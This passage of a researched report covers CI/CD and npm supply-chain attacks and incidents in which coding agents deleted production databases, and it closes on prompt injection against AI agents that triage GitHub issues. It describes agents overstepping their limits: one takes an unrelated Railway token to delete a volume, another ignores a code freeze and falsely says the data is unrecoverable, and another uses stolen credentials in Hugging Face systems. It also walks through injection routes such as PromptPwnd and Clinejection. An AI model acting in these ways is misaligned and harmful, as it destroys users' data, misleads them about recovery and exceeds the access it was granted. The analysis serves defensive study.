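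The new check catches only the most common form of the mistake. A workflow can still fetch a stranger's code with ordinary Git commands or download it from an unrelated repository. The check also doesn't cover workflows triggered by a comment, so version 7 would not have protected elementary-data.

GitHub planned to add the check to the older supported versions of checkout on 16 July. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reported two weeks later that workflows using a general tag such as "v4" had received it automatically, but workflows pinned to an exact version had not. Pinning stops an attacker from changing the code a workflow uses, but it also stops GitHub from fixing that code. The advice to pin after tj-actions was sound, but developers who followed it had to update checkout themselves to get protection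 against pwn requests.

A week after the checkout release, GitHub restricted the cache, where workflows store files, such as downloaded components, to speed up later runs. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that any workflow could previously write to the main branch's cache, even if an outsider had started it. A trusted workflow might later load the altered files and run them with its greater access. Researcher Adnan Khan had shown in 2024 that this attack worked from a job with a read-only token and no secrets.

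Attackers used the method that December against Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. They poisoned the cache by putting commands in a branch name that a workflow then ran. The project's release workflow then built two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more with a publishing token that nobody had revoked. Narrowing GITHUB_TOKEN would not have stopped either pair, because the first came through the shared cache and the second through an old credential. GitHub closed the route through the cache eighteen months after the attack.

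Also in June, GitHub (2026) released a preview of rules that administrators can set for a repository or a whole organisation. One kind lists the people and programs that may start workflows, and another lists the permitted triggers. Until then, anyone who could write to a repository could also start its workflows, so an attacker with a stolen account could edit a workflow file and have GitHub run it. A company can now let a contractor submit code without letting them start a deployment. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that the rules left preview on 17 September and could target individual workflow files.

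GitHub then used these rules to change a default for existing projects, adding a rule that blocks "pull_request_target" to every public repository with no applicable trigger policy. Private repositories are exempt. At first the rule ran in "evaluate mode", in which workflows still run and GitHub records the ones it would have blocked. GitHub scheduled enforcement for 2 November 2026, then postponed it to 2 December. In late November its documentation still listed the rule as in evaluate mode.

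GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) also announced two-hour rehearsals of the block on 9 and 16 November, during which affected workflows would fail with an explanation. Owners who need the trigger can allow it for particular workflow files. The rehearsals were a sensible way to reach people who don't read announcements, but a small project that received no pull requests during those four hours would not have noticed them.

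### Whether to change the setting for everyone

GitHub has exempted existing users mainly because the change would break their workflows. When it released the permissions tool in 2023, it wrote that a read-only token could disrupt workflows that "just work" with full access, and that even a careful owner could easily overlook a permission in a complicated workflow. This concern is fair, since a release job that has pushed version numbers to the repository for five years would fail on the day of the switch, and the person who wrote it may have left.

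Houwing objects that many of the protections added over the past year are still optional for existing organisations. Those organisations have the oldest workflows, and their administrators have to learn about each new setting, test it and turn it on. On GitHub's free plan, they have to set the trigger rules one repository at a time. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem adopts the tools. That seems a lot to expect, given how few repositories pinned their actions when GitHub only recommended it.

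InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* gives GitHub more credit, noting that many of the 2026 changes alter defaults instead of adding options. But it adds that the automatic changes are the moderate ones, and that users have to opt in to the strongest protections. The record in GitHub Actions mostly supports this. GitHub applied the new cache rule and the checkout restriction to existing projects, and each removed a specific, rarely needed ability. It left lockfiles optional, although they would have protected users of changed-files and Trivy's actions.

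Even people who want the stricter rules need time to adopt them. By 18 November 2026, Fiedler and Larson had applied a trigger policy to the organisation that runs PyPI. In the organisation that develops the Python language, Larson was still moving the last few repositories away from the dangerous triggers before turning the policy on there. Both are full-time security specialists and needed to do this work by hand, so a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends is unlikely to do it unprompted.

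The stronger argument for changing defaults is still Saltzer and Schroeder's, that people notice missing access but overlook excess access. The owner of a broken labelling workflow can restore its permission with a line or two, whereas the theft at Trivy led to other projects losing their credentials too. GitHub can now also reduce the disruption by showing owners what a rule would block, trying the block for a few hours and letting them make exceptions. It could presumably do the same for the token. An organisation that predates February 2023 and has never changed the setting still gives write access to every workflow without a permissions block.

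## npm: limits on publishing tokens after a self-spreading worm

Write access to a repository is more dangerous when the repository's workflows can also use a credential for publishing the software. JavaScript projects mostly publish through npm, GitHub's package registry, which receives over 30,000 packages a day, according to GitHub. Until 2025, a project that wanted CI to publish its releases normally created an npm token and stored it as a secret in the CI service.

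The oldest kind, the classic token, had no expiry date and let its holder publish any package its owner maintained. If a maintainer of 80 packages used one to automate the release of a single package, anyone who broke into that CI job could publish new versions of all 80. The attacker didn't need to change any source code, because npm accepted whatever file the token's holder uploaded as the next version.

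npm was just as permissive on the installing side. If a package contained an install script, npm ran it automatically, along with the scripts of all the packages it depended on. Some packages need this, for instance to compile a component for the user's computer. But the script could read whatever the person installing it could read, which on a developer's laptop or a runner often included another npm token.

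### Nx: from a pull request title to a publishing token

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million installs a week. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), an account from the company behind Nx, the attackers put commands in the title of a pull request, and a workflow with a pwn request flaw ran them. The workflow's token could write to the repository because Nx still had GitHub's pre-2023 default. The attackers used that access to run an altered script in the publishing workflow, which held the npm token.

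The attackers published 19 malicious versions of eight packages, which stayed online for about four hours. An install script searched each user's computer for secrets, tried to use any AI tools it found there, such as Claude and Gemini, and posted the results in public GitHub repositories.

The attackers needed write access to reach the npm token, so a read-only workflow token would probably have stopped this attack, though not the ones on tj-actions and Trivy.

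Nx could tell that the releases were false because they had no provenance, a signed record of the repository and workflow that built a package. But npm still installed packages without provenance. Nx then stopped publishing with npm tokens and required a person to approve each release with a two-factor login.

### Shai-Hulud: each token led to more

Less than three weeks later, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, malware that automated the next step by stealing npm tokens and using them to publish itself. When a maintainer installed an infected package, the install script looked for a token on the maintainer's machine. If it found one, the worm added itself to packages that the token allowed it to publish and released them as new versions. It spread further when other maintainers with tokens installed those versions.

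GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) dates the first report of the worm to 14 September 2025. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. A press report summarised in Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure is probably for versions rather than packages.

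The worm also collected credentials for other services. In a second wave that November, it could destroy data, and it registered infected machines as runners so the attacker could send them commands. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warned that an attacker could save some of the stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

### What GitHub changed

PyPI had introduced a better way to publish, called trusted publishing, in April 2023, and npm added it on 31 July 2025, less than four weeks before the Nx attack. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package, and the publishing job then identifies itself with an OIDC statement instead of a stored token. GitHub had planned to let package maintainers adopt this at their own pace. After Shai-Hulud, it urged them to switch as soon as possible and announced limits on other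 ways to publish.

The limits centred on granular tokens, whose owner chooses which packages they cover and when they expire. In September, GitHub planned to cap their lifetime at seven days. But according to heise's *After major attack*, the version it introduced in October made seven days the default and 90 the maximum.

| Date | Change | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Trusted publishing | No |
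| 13 October 2025 | New granular tokens last at most 90 days | Yes |
| 9 December 2025 | Classic tokens stop working, and logins last two hours | Yes |
| 22 May 2026 | Staged publishing | No |
| 8 July 2026 | npm v12 no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies | Default in v12, with exceptions allowed |
| 31 July 2026 | Tokens that skip two-factor login can't manage accounts or create tokens | Yes |
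| January 2027 (planned) | Those tokens can't publish directly | Yes |

Jenkins, AWS and GitHub Actions had mostly exempted existing users from their changes, but GitHub revoked every npm classic token on the same day. It announced in *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) that nobody could recover or recreate one. GitHub was less strict about two-factor login for publishing, which became the default for new packages while existing packages kept their settings.

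Maintainers could still create a granular token that let build jobs skip the two-factor check, because a CI job can't tap a security key (*two factor authentication across package registries*, 2026). Such a token covered fewer packages than a classic one and eventually expired, but until then a thief could use it just as easily.

A shorter token lifetime helps most against thieves who save tokens for later, and much less against a worm. In May 2026, attackers using one maintainer's account published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, according to research cited in VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Even a token due to expire that afternoon would have lasted long enough. GitHub responded by cancelling all tokens that could both publish and skip two-factor login. Microsoft puts the number at 61,274, so many maintainers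 were still relying on this exception five months after classic tokens ended.

Three days after that reset, GitHub released staged publishing. A CI job uploads the new version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a two-factor login. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with trusted publishing and allowing the workflow only to stage releases. Somebody then has to be available for every release, which is one of the things automation was supposed to avoid. Staged publishing is still optional, but since September 2026 maintainers who set up trusted publishing have had to opt in to direct publishing.

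The change to install scripts addresses how the worm ran. npm v12 runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project lists that package as trusted, but developers who keep an older version of npm don't get this default. pnpm, a rival installer, blocked these scripts in January 2025, eight months before Shai-Hulud, according to a post on blog.stephane-robert.info (2026). npm could probably have done so earlier too, though it presumably had more old projects to break.

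### Broken releases and a short list of providers

Maintainers complained that the new limits broke their release automation. A granular token that expires after 90 days needs replacing at least four times a year, and if nobody replaces it in time, the next release fails. CircleCI's *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry* told customers whose jobs had stopped working to create new tokens and track the expiry dates.

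CircleCI's customers had no alternative to tokens, because npm accepted trusted publishing only from GitHub Actions and GitLab. CircleCI had adapted its system and was waiting for approval, which came in April 2026, four months after GitHub revoked the classic tokens. The post on blog.stephane-robert.info criticizes trusted publishing for tying the security of the whole ecosystem to a few large CI platforms and leaving everyone else on tokens. Adding CircleCI reduced the problem, but the worry is still reasonable, especially since GitHub owns npm and also runs one of the approved CI services.

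Some projects still needed a token after adopting trusted publishing. npm allowed only one configuration per package, so a project that released its stable and test versions from separate workflows had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token for one of them. GitHub lifted this limit over a year after launching trusted publishing (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

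GitHub responded to most of these complaints by adjusting the timetable and supplying the missing tools. GitHub (2025) postponed the revocation of classic tokens from 19 November to 9 December so that it could release a command-line tool for managing granular tokens on the same day. It temporarily restored an old login method that some versions of Yarn, another installer, depended on. In February 2026 it let maintainers set up trusted publishing for many packages at once. These changes were useful, but several came after the deadline that had made them necessary.

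Other critics thought GitHub had chosen the wrong remedy. InfoQ describes a Hacker News discussion in which the main demand was for authors to sign their own packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. One commenter replied that if attackers control the build system, it will sign their malicious packages too, which is true if the signing key is stored there. Keeping the key on the author's own computer would have much the same effect as staged publishing, and would also require the author to be present for each release.

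### How later attacks got through

When npm launched trusted publishing, GitHub promised workflow-specific credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused" (*npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025). In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular group of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes (InfoQ's summary of the project's report, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) explains that they used a pwn request to poison the project's cache, then took the OIDC token from a runner's memory. The project had no stored npm token to steal, but npm accepted the releases because they came through TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing link.

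The largest later attack, ChainDrop, used both trusted publishing and stolen tokens. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) counts 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours on 4 August 2026. The attack began when attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. They added malicious code to three of his repositories and created releases, and the projects' own workflows published 11 infected packages with valid provenance. Missing provenance had exposed the false Nx releases, but that check could not detect these packages. Likhith observes that provenance shows which version of the code a workflow built, but not whether anyone authorised it.

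The worm itself spread to the other 433 packages, mostly through stolen credentials. Microsoft found that the worm checked each npm token for permission to publish and the ability to skip two-factor login. Four days earlier, GitHub had stopped such tokens from managing accounts, but they can still publish until a change planned for January 2027. If that change had already been in place, it would probably have stopped most of the spread. It would not have protected the first 11 packages, because their workflows used no npm token. For those, the maintainer would have needed staged publishing, which would have required the attackers to get past his npm login as well.

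ChainDrop's code normally ran from an install script, so npm v12's new default would have blocked it on machines that had upgraded. But attackers have other ways to run code. In July 2026, six days after v12's release, Microsoft (2026) found packages from the AsyncAPI project containing malware that ran when a program loaded them. ChainDrop also used stolen GitHub credentials to add settings files to other projects. Opening one of those projects in the editor Visual Studio Code, or starting a session there with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, could run the worm even if the user installed nothing from npm.

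In late July, GitHub also announced that npm would scan new packages for malware before anyone could install them. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September, researchers found an already public Shai-Hulud payload in four new releases. The same month, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another malicious package with valid trusted-publishing provenance.

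Revoking a token stolen by the worm can also trigger further damage. In October 2026, a variant infected a release of the tensorlake package and stole Claude settings files and AWS credentials, among other things. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the variant installed a program to monitor the stolen GitHub token and delete the user's home directory if anybody revoked it. ChainDrop could install a similar program. Revoking the stolen credential was among the first steps Codecov and Heroku took, and it is still necessary, but Likhith advises victims to remove the monitoring program first. This leaves the thief with a working token while victims look for the program.

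## Coding agents that deleted production databases

The npm worms searched developers' computers because those computers hold many useful credentials. A coding agent, which writes and runs software at a developer's request, works on the same computers and can usually read the same files. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live data with no attacker involved.

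### Signed in as the developer

A coding agent normally runs under the developer's own account, because the developer starts it from an editor or a command line. It can then open any file the developer can, including files with tokens in them, and read the environment variables of the programs it starts. In *Railway's security incident*, written for the database company Prisma, Datta (2026) lists database passwords, API keys and cloud credentials among the things developers often keep in such variables. Some of these credentials can't be restricted to fewer permissions. Prisma has no read-only version of the password to its own hosted databases, so anyone with the password to one can read and change everything in it.

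Agents also inherit developers' logins. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, offers a one-command setup for coding agents, and its sample session leaves the agent "signed in as you". In September, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced another connection for agents, which uses the developer's existing command-line login. This is convenient because the agent can put an application online without an account of its own, but it can also reach everything else the developer can, even when its task needs almost none of that access. Miller and colleagues' old complaint that a program gets the full access of the account it runs under matters more here because no programmer has set the agent's steps in advance.

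### PocketOS: a token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on 24 April 2026 the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live records.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage where a database keeps its files. PocketOS rented its volumes from Railway. The agent searched for a Railway token, found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task, and sent a single request to Railway's API, the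 interface that programs use. The deletion took nine seconds. The important part of such a request looks like this:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "example-volume-id") }
```

The request identified the volume only by an ID, which doesn't show whether the volume contains test data or a company's live records. Railway's API checked the token and deleted the volume immediately.

Reports conflict about which credential the agent found. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was an AWS key. Crane and Railway both say it was a Railway token, and they are almost certainly right, because the request they both reproduce went to Railway's own address, where an AWS key would not have worked. Railway's statement on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, adds that the token was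 "account scoped", meaning it worked on everything in the account.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. He says that nothing in Railway's setup warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

He also claims that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, but concedes that users could not easily see which to choose and that "the path of least resistance" led to the broadest. Railway had known since at least January that people found this difficult. When it introduced a new login method that month, Railway (2026) described users who created a token and had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

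Railway's *Public API*, its guide for programmers, suggests that both men are partly right. An account token covers everything, a workspace token covers one team's projects, and a project token covers one environment, such as staging or production, within one project. The guide describes no token that can manage domains but not delete volumes. The narrowest token a careful customer could have chosen was a project token. If the domains belonged to the live service, as custom domains usually do, that token would have had to cover production and could probably have deleted the same volume.

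### The missing backups

Crane found that the volume's backups had disappeared with it. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted its backups, but he had missed this. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment processor was still charging some of his newer customers, although the restored database had no accounts for them.

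Railway's account of the backups differs slightly. According to Abdelwahab, deleting the volume also triggered deletion of its backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Railway eventually recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

The loss turned out to be temporary, although some reports still describe it as permanent. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane could not plan around a backup that was impossible to see or restore at the time, and Crane's customers had to get through that Saturday without one.

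### What the model got wrong

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model writes such an explanation after the fact, and it may not describe what led to the action. The main facts don't depend on the agent's explanation, because Railway separately confirmed the token and the request.

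On those facts, the model made at least two serious mistakes. It treated deleting storage as a way to fix a login problem, and it used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Crane's project had safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, but neither stopped the request. The rule the agent quoted in its explanation prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, but didn't mention storage. A sensible reader would have understood that deleting a database was worse, but a list of forbidden actions always has gaps, as Hardy found when he considered which files Tymshare's compiler should refuse to overwrite.

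The incident involved three separate permission faults. The token gave access to far more than domain names, it was stored in a file the agent could read, and Railway's API deleted volumes permanently.

A person had already run into the last of these. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, a customer describes finding two volumes attached to one database on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one of them through the same API, but chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the API bypassed the 48-hour period in which volumes deleted through the dashboard could be restored.

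Railway's staff therefore knew about the gap before an agent found it. When Railway closed the gap, its *Changelog #0288* (2026) said that "A human hesitates before a bad command", while an agent moves on to its next tool. This is probably partly true, since agents work faster and take more steps. But the customer on 13 April was also trying to solve a problem under pressure, and if they hesitated, it didn't help.

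### Replit: one database for testing and live use

Replit's AI agent builds applications from users' descriptions, and Replit then hosts them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application for its members. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, dates the deletion of the production database to 18 July.

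SaaStr recounts that after nine days of work, the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. When database queries then returned no results, it responded by running destructive commands.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the claim and started again, the loss could have become permanent.

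The PocketOS agent had to look for a credential, but Replit had given its agent direct access to the live data. At the time, a Replit application used one database for both development and live use. SaaStr says it had never occurred to them that the two shared a database, though some users did know. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a forum thread from before Replit changed this, one user asks how to avoid overwriting live data with an update, and another answers that the platform doesn't directly allow separate databases.

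The code freeze was just as weak. It existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit's design had no means of enforcing it. The model was clearly at fault for not following eleven explicit instructions, but a freeze that depends on the model following instructions gives no protection when it doesn't. If Lemkin had been able to switch the agent to read-only access, he would not have needed to warn it at all.

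### Testing the earlier remedies

Earlier sections described several ways to limit the damage a program can do. Four of them bear on these deletions:

| Remedy | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to certain actions | Would have stopped the deletion | Little help with a shared database |
| Separate production access | Would have stopped it if the agent could not read the production token | Would have stopped it |
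| Confirmation before deletion | Would have helped only if a person had to confirm | The same |
| Backups under another account | Would have reduced the loss | Useful, but Replit's own rollback was enough |

A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted a volume. Replit's agent was harder to limit this way because it was building the application, so it needed to create, change and sometimes delete tables. While test and live records were in the same database, the permissions it needed for that work also let it destroy live data. Replit had to separate the databases before narrower permissions could help much.

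Separating production access is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's suggestion of a second identity for unrelated work. If Crane's developers had used such an identity for staging, and kept the production token where that identity could not read it, the agent would have remained stuck on its mismatched credential and had to ask for help. That would have been annoying for the developer but much better than what happened. The drawback is that developers have to switch identities whenever they repair the live system, and those who find this tedious will be tempted to keep both sets of keys in the same place.

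Confirmation is more complicated than it looks. Crane wanted deletions to require a step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message or email. This matters because an API that merely asked for the word "DELETE" would be asking the agent to add one more word to its request. But a real human step would also stop the legitimate scripts that delete old volumes at night. Abdelwahab points out that CI jobs had long relied on Railway's API carrying out commands without further questions. (Approval prompts have other weaknesses, mainly that people get used to clicking them.)

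Delaying the deletion avoids most of this conflict. The script gets a response immediately and continues, while the provider keeps the data for two days in case somebody objects. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough. His service would still have gone down until somebody restored the volume, but his customers might have lost an hour's bookings instead of three months'.

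Keeping backups under a separate account is the only one of the four remedies that works when the others have failed for a reason nobody foresaw. It would not have prevented either deletion, and restoring a backup loses any changes made since it was taken. Crane had a backup that survived, but it was far too old.

### What Railway changed

Within a week, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to volumes deleted through the API, publicly citing the agent incident as the reason. It also began delaying the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab concluded that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is fair for the deletion of volumes, but an agent that finds a database password can still empty every table inside a volume, and the delay does not protect against that.

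The tokens have changed much less. Soon after the incident, customers asked for tokens with narrower permissions in a forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and Railway promised to make the scope of each token clearer. In November 2026, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that workspace administrators could see and revoke all of their workspace's tokens. Until then, only a token's creator could do so, which meant that a company could not easily find tokens left behind by a former employee. But the API guide still describes the same three kinds of token, and Railway tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

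*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Railway cancelled every existing token on 21 October 2026, after an unrelated attack by outsiders. This would have disabled any forgotten tokens like Crane's. Customers then had to create replacements from the same menu.

Railway would prefer agents to use its remote MCP server, which uses a common standard for linking AI agents to other software. The developer logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This is a clear improvement on a permanent token in a file. But Abdelwahab overstates the benefit when he writes that it makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue", since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Adding a safer connection also doesn't remove the unsafe one. The PocketOS agent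 searched for a token that would let it carry out an action, and it would have found the same file even if Railway had also offered it a safer connection.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". SaaStr reported that within 72 hours he had announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed most of this but noted that a planning mode is not an enforced code freeze.

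Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation began with new applications. Jenkins, AWS and GitHub Actions followed the same pattern. Copying an older Replit application also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used the same data. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

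Replit now says that the agent can't modify the production database and can examine live data only through a read-only copy. If the agent changes the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, the change reaches the production database when the user publishes. Replit first flags anything that could remove data and waits for approval. Users can restore an existing production database to an earlier moment, and they have seven days to ask for one they deleted to be brought back.

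Replit's remedy is stronger than Railway's because it took away the agent's permission to change live data directly, whereas Railway made one kind of deletion reversible. Replit could do this more easily because it runs both the agent and the database. Railway controls neither Cursor nor the files on a customer's laptop, and it can't easily tell whether a request with a valid token came from a person, a script or an agent.

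Some Replit users would like the old arrangement back for what Saltzer called "short-term programming convenience," even though an agent writes their code. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one writes that they understand the reasons for separate databases but find them "a little annoying" during rapid development. Another suggests pointing the live application at the development database, which would work but would also give the agent write access to the live data again.

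### Other cases

Deletions of this kind have continued. In July 2026, a Russian security news site reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. That developer was less lucky than Crane or Lemkin. Antipov, too, draws a lesson about unrestricted permissions.

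These cases are good evidence about which permissions were dangerous, but they can't show how common such accidents are. Crane lists several other complaints about Cursor, including a user who lost a dissertation and a deletion said to have cost $57,000, but he was building a case against the company and had already consulted lawyers. The AI Incident Database depends on what people report, and a developer whose agent deletes a test database, or who quickly restores everything from a backup, has little reason to report it. Neither source counts the agents that deleted nothing.

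According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test used stolen credentials in July 2026 to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agent collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company says it then revoked and replaced the affected credentials.

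## Agents in build pipelines that read text from strangers

Nobody was trying to mislead the agents that deleted the PocketOS and Replit databases. Agents in CI workflows are easier to mislead deliberately, because many of them read text that anyone on the internet can write. Popular projects receive more issues (GitHub's name for bug reports and requests) and pull requests than their maintainers can handle, so some maintainers have an agent sort new issues or review proposed code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a ready-made GitHub action for this. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's action, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

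### How an issue becomes an instruction

A typical issue-sorting workflow runs like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue, which on most public projects requires only a GitHub account.
2. GitHub starts the workflow and gives the job a token for the repository. The job usually also has a key for the AI company's service.
3. The workflow inserts the issue's title and text into a prompt, next to the maintainer's instructions.
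4. The model reads the whole prompt and chooses which tools to use. Some projects let it edit issues, and others let it run any command on the runner.
5. The tools act with the job's access, regardless of whose words led the model to use them.

If the stranger's text looks enough like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it works much like the misuse of Hardy's compiler. The Tymshare customer could not write to the billing file, but chose the file name for a compiler that could. In a build pipeline, the stranger writes part of the prompt for a job that can edit the project and read its keys, which the stranger can't do directly.

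Tymshare could repair the compiler because the customer's file name always arrived in a known place, but a prompt has no such place for a stranger's words. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model predicts what text should come next from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for data.

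Filters don't solve the problem either. A programmer can stop commands hidden in a branch name, like those hackerbot-claw used, because only a few characters have special meaning in a shell. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack on an agent requires no valid code, only wording that influences the model. A filter can block a known phrase, but the attacker can keep rewording the request.

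David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, the rule would let an agent that reads a stranger's issue do little more than post comments. The agent couldn't add a label, since strangers normally can't. Most useful agents therefore need slightly more privileges than the rule allows, and their owners have to decide how much more to grant.

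### Google's issue sorter and the wider count

In December 2025, *PromptPwnd*, by Daelman of Aikido Security, showed that this attack worked on a workflow from Google's repository for its command-line agent, Gemini CLI. Aikido tested a private copy with dummy credentials.

The agent sorted issues and could run only four commands, one to print text and three to view, comment on and edit issues. But its environment also held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. The researchers' issue led the agent to copy credentials into the issue's text, which anyone could have read on the real project.

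The agent needed only to read one issue and choose its labels, not to see a cloud token or rewrite what people had posted. But GitHub uses the same command to add a label and to edit an issue's text, so a list of permitted commands could not allow one without the other. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, said the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies but did not name them. Wang and colleagues provide a better estimate of how common the flaws are. They ran an automated checker on 13,392 workflows that used AI and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws, or fewer than four per hundred workflows, though the checker may have missed others. They reported 187 of the flaws to maintainers and had received 26 replies by the time they wrote the paper.

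Many of these flaws probably exist because somebody turned off a safe default. Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions normally run only when the person who triggers them has write access to the repository. A maintainer who wants the agent to help with strangers' issues has to turn that check off, which lets anyone, including an attacker, trigger the agent. Developers had similarly made "pull_request_target" unsafe by adding one line for a useful purpose.

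### Cline: a narrow token and an open shell

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude answered and sorted new issues from any GitHub user. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the workflow's token could only read the repository and write to issues. Those permissions were roughly what the job needed, and narrower than those of many GitHub Actions tokens at the time.

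But the agent could also run any shell command on the runner. Adnan Khan, who had demonstrated attacks on GitHub's cache in 2024, found the flaw and describes it in *Clinejection*. In a copy of the repository, he got the agent to run his code on every attempt, using only the title of an issue. On the real project, an attacker could then have planted altered files in the cache that all the project's workflows shared. The nightly release workflow loaded files from that cache and held the project's publishing tokens, which could publish ordinary releases as well as nightly ones.

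Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The developers checked a dashboard that showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked. On 17 February, an intruder used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, without the user's consent. The release was otherwise identical to the previous one and stayed up for about eight hours.

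The intruder probably got the token through the issue-sorting agent, but nobody has proved it. Cline's report explains how the flaw could expose the token, but does not identify an issue that anyone used to steal it. Khan found that several nightly releases had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that matched his own cache-attack tool. He calls the agent the most obvious route, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. The day after he published his findings, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working npm credentials for Cline.

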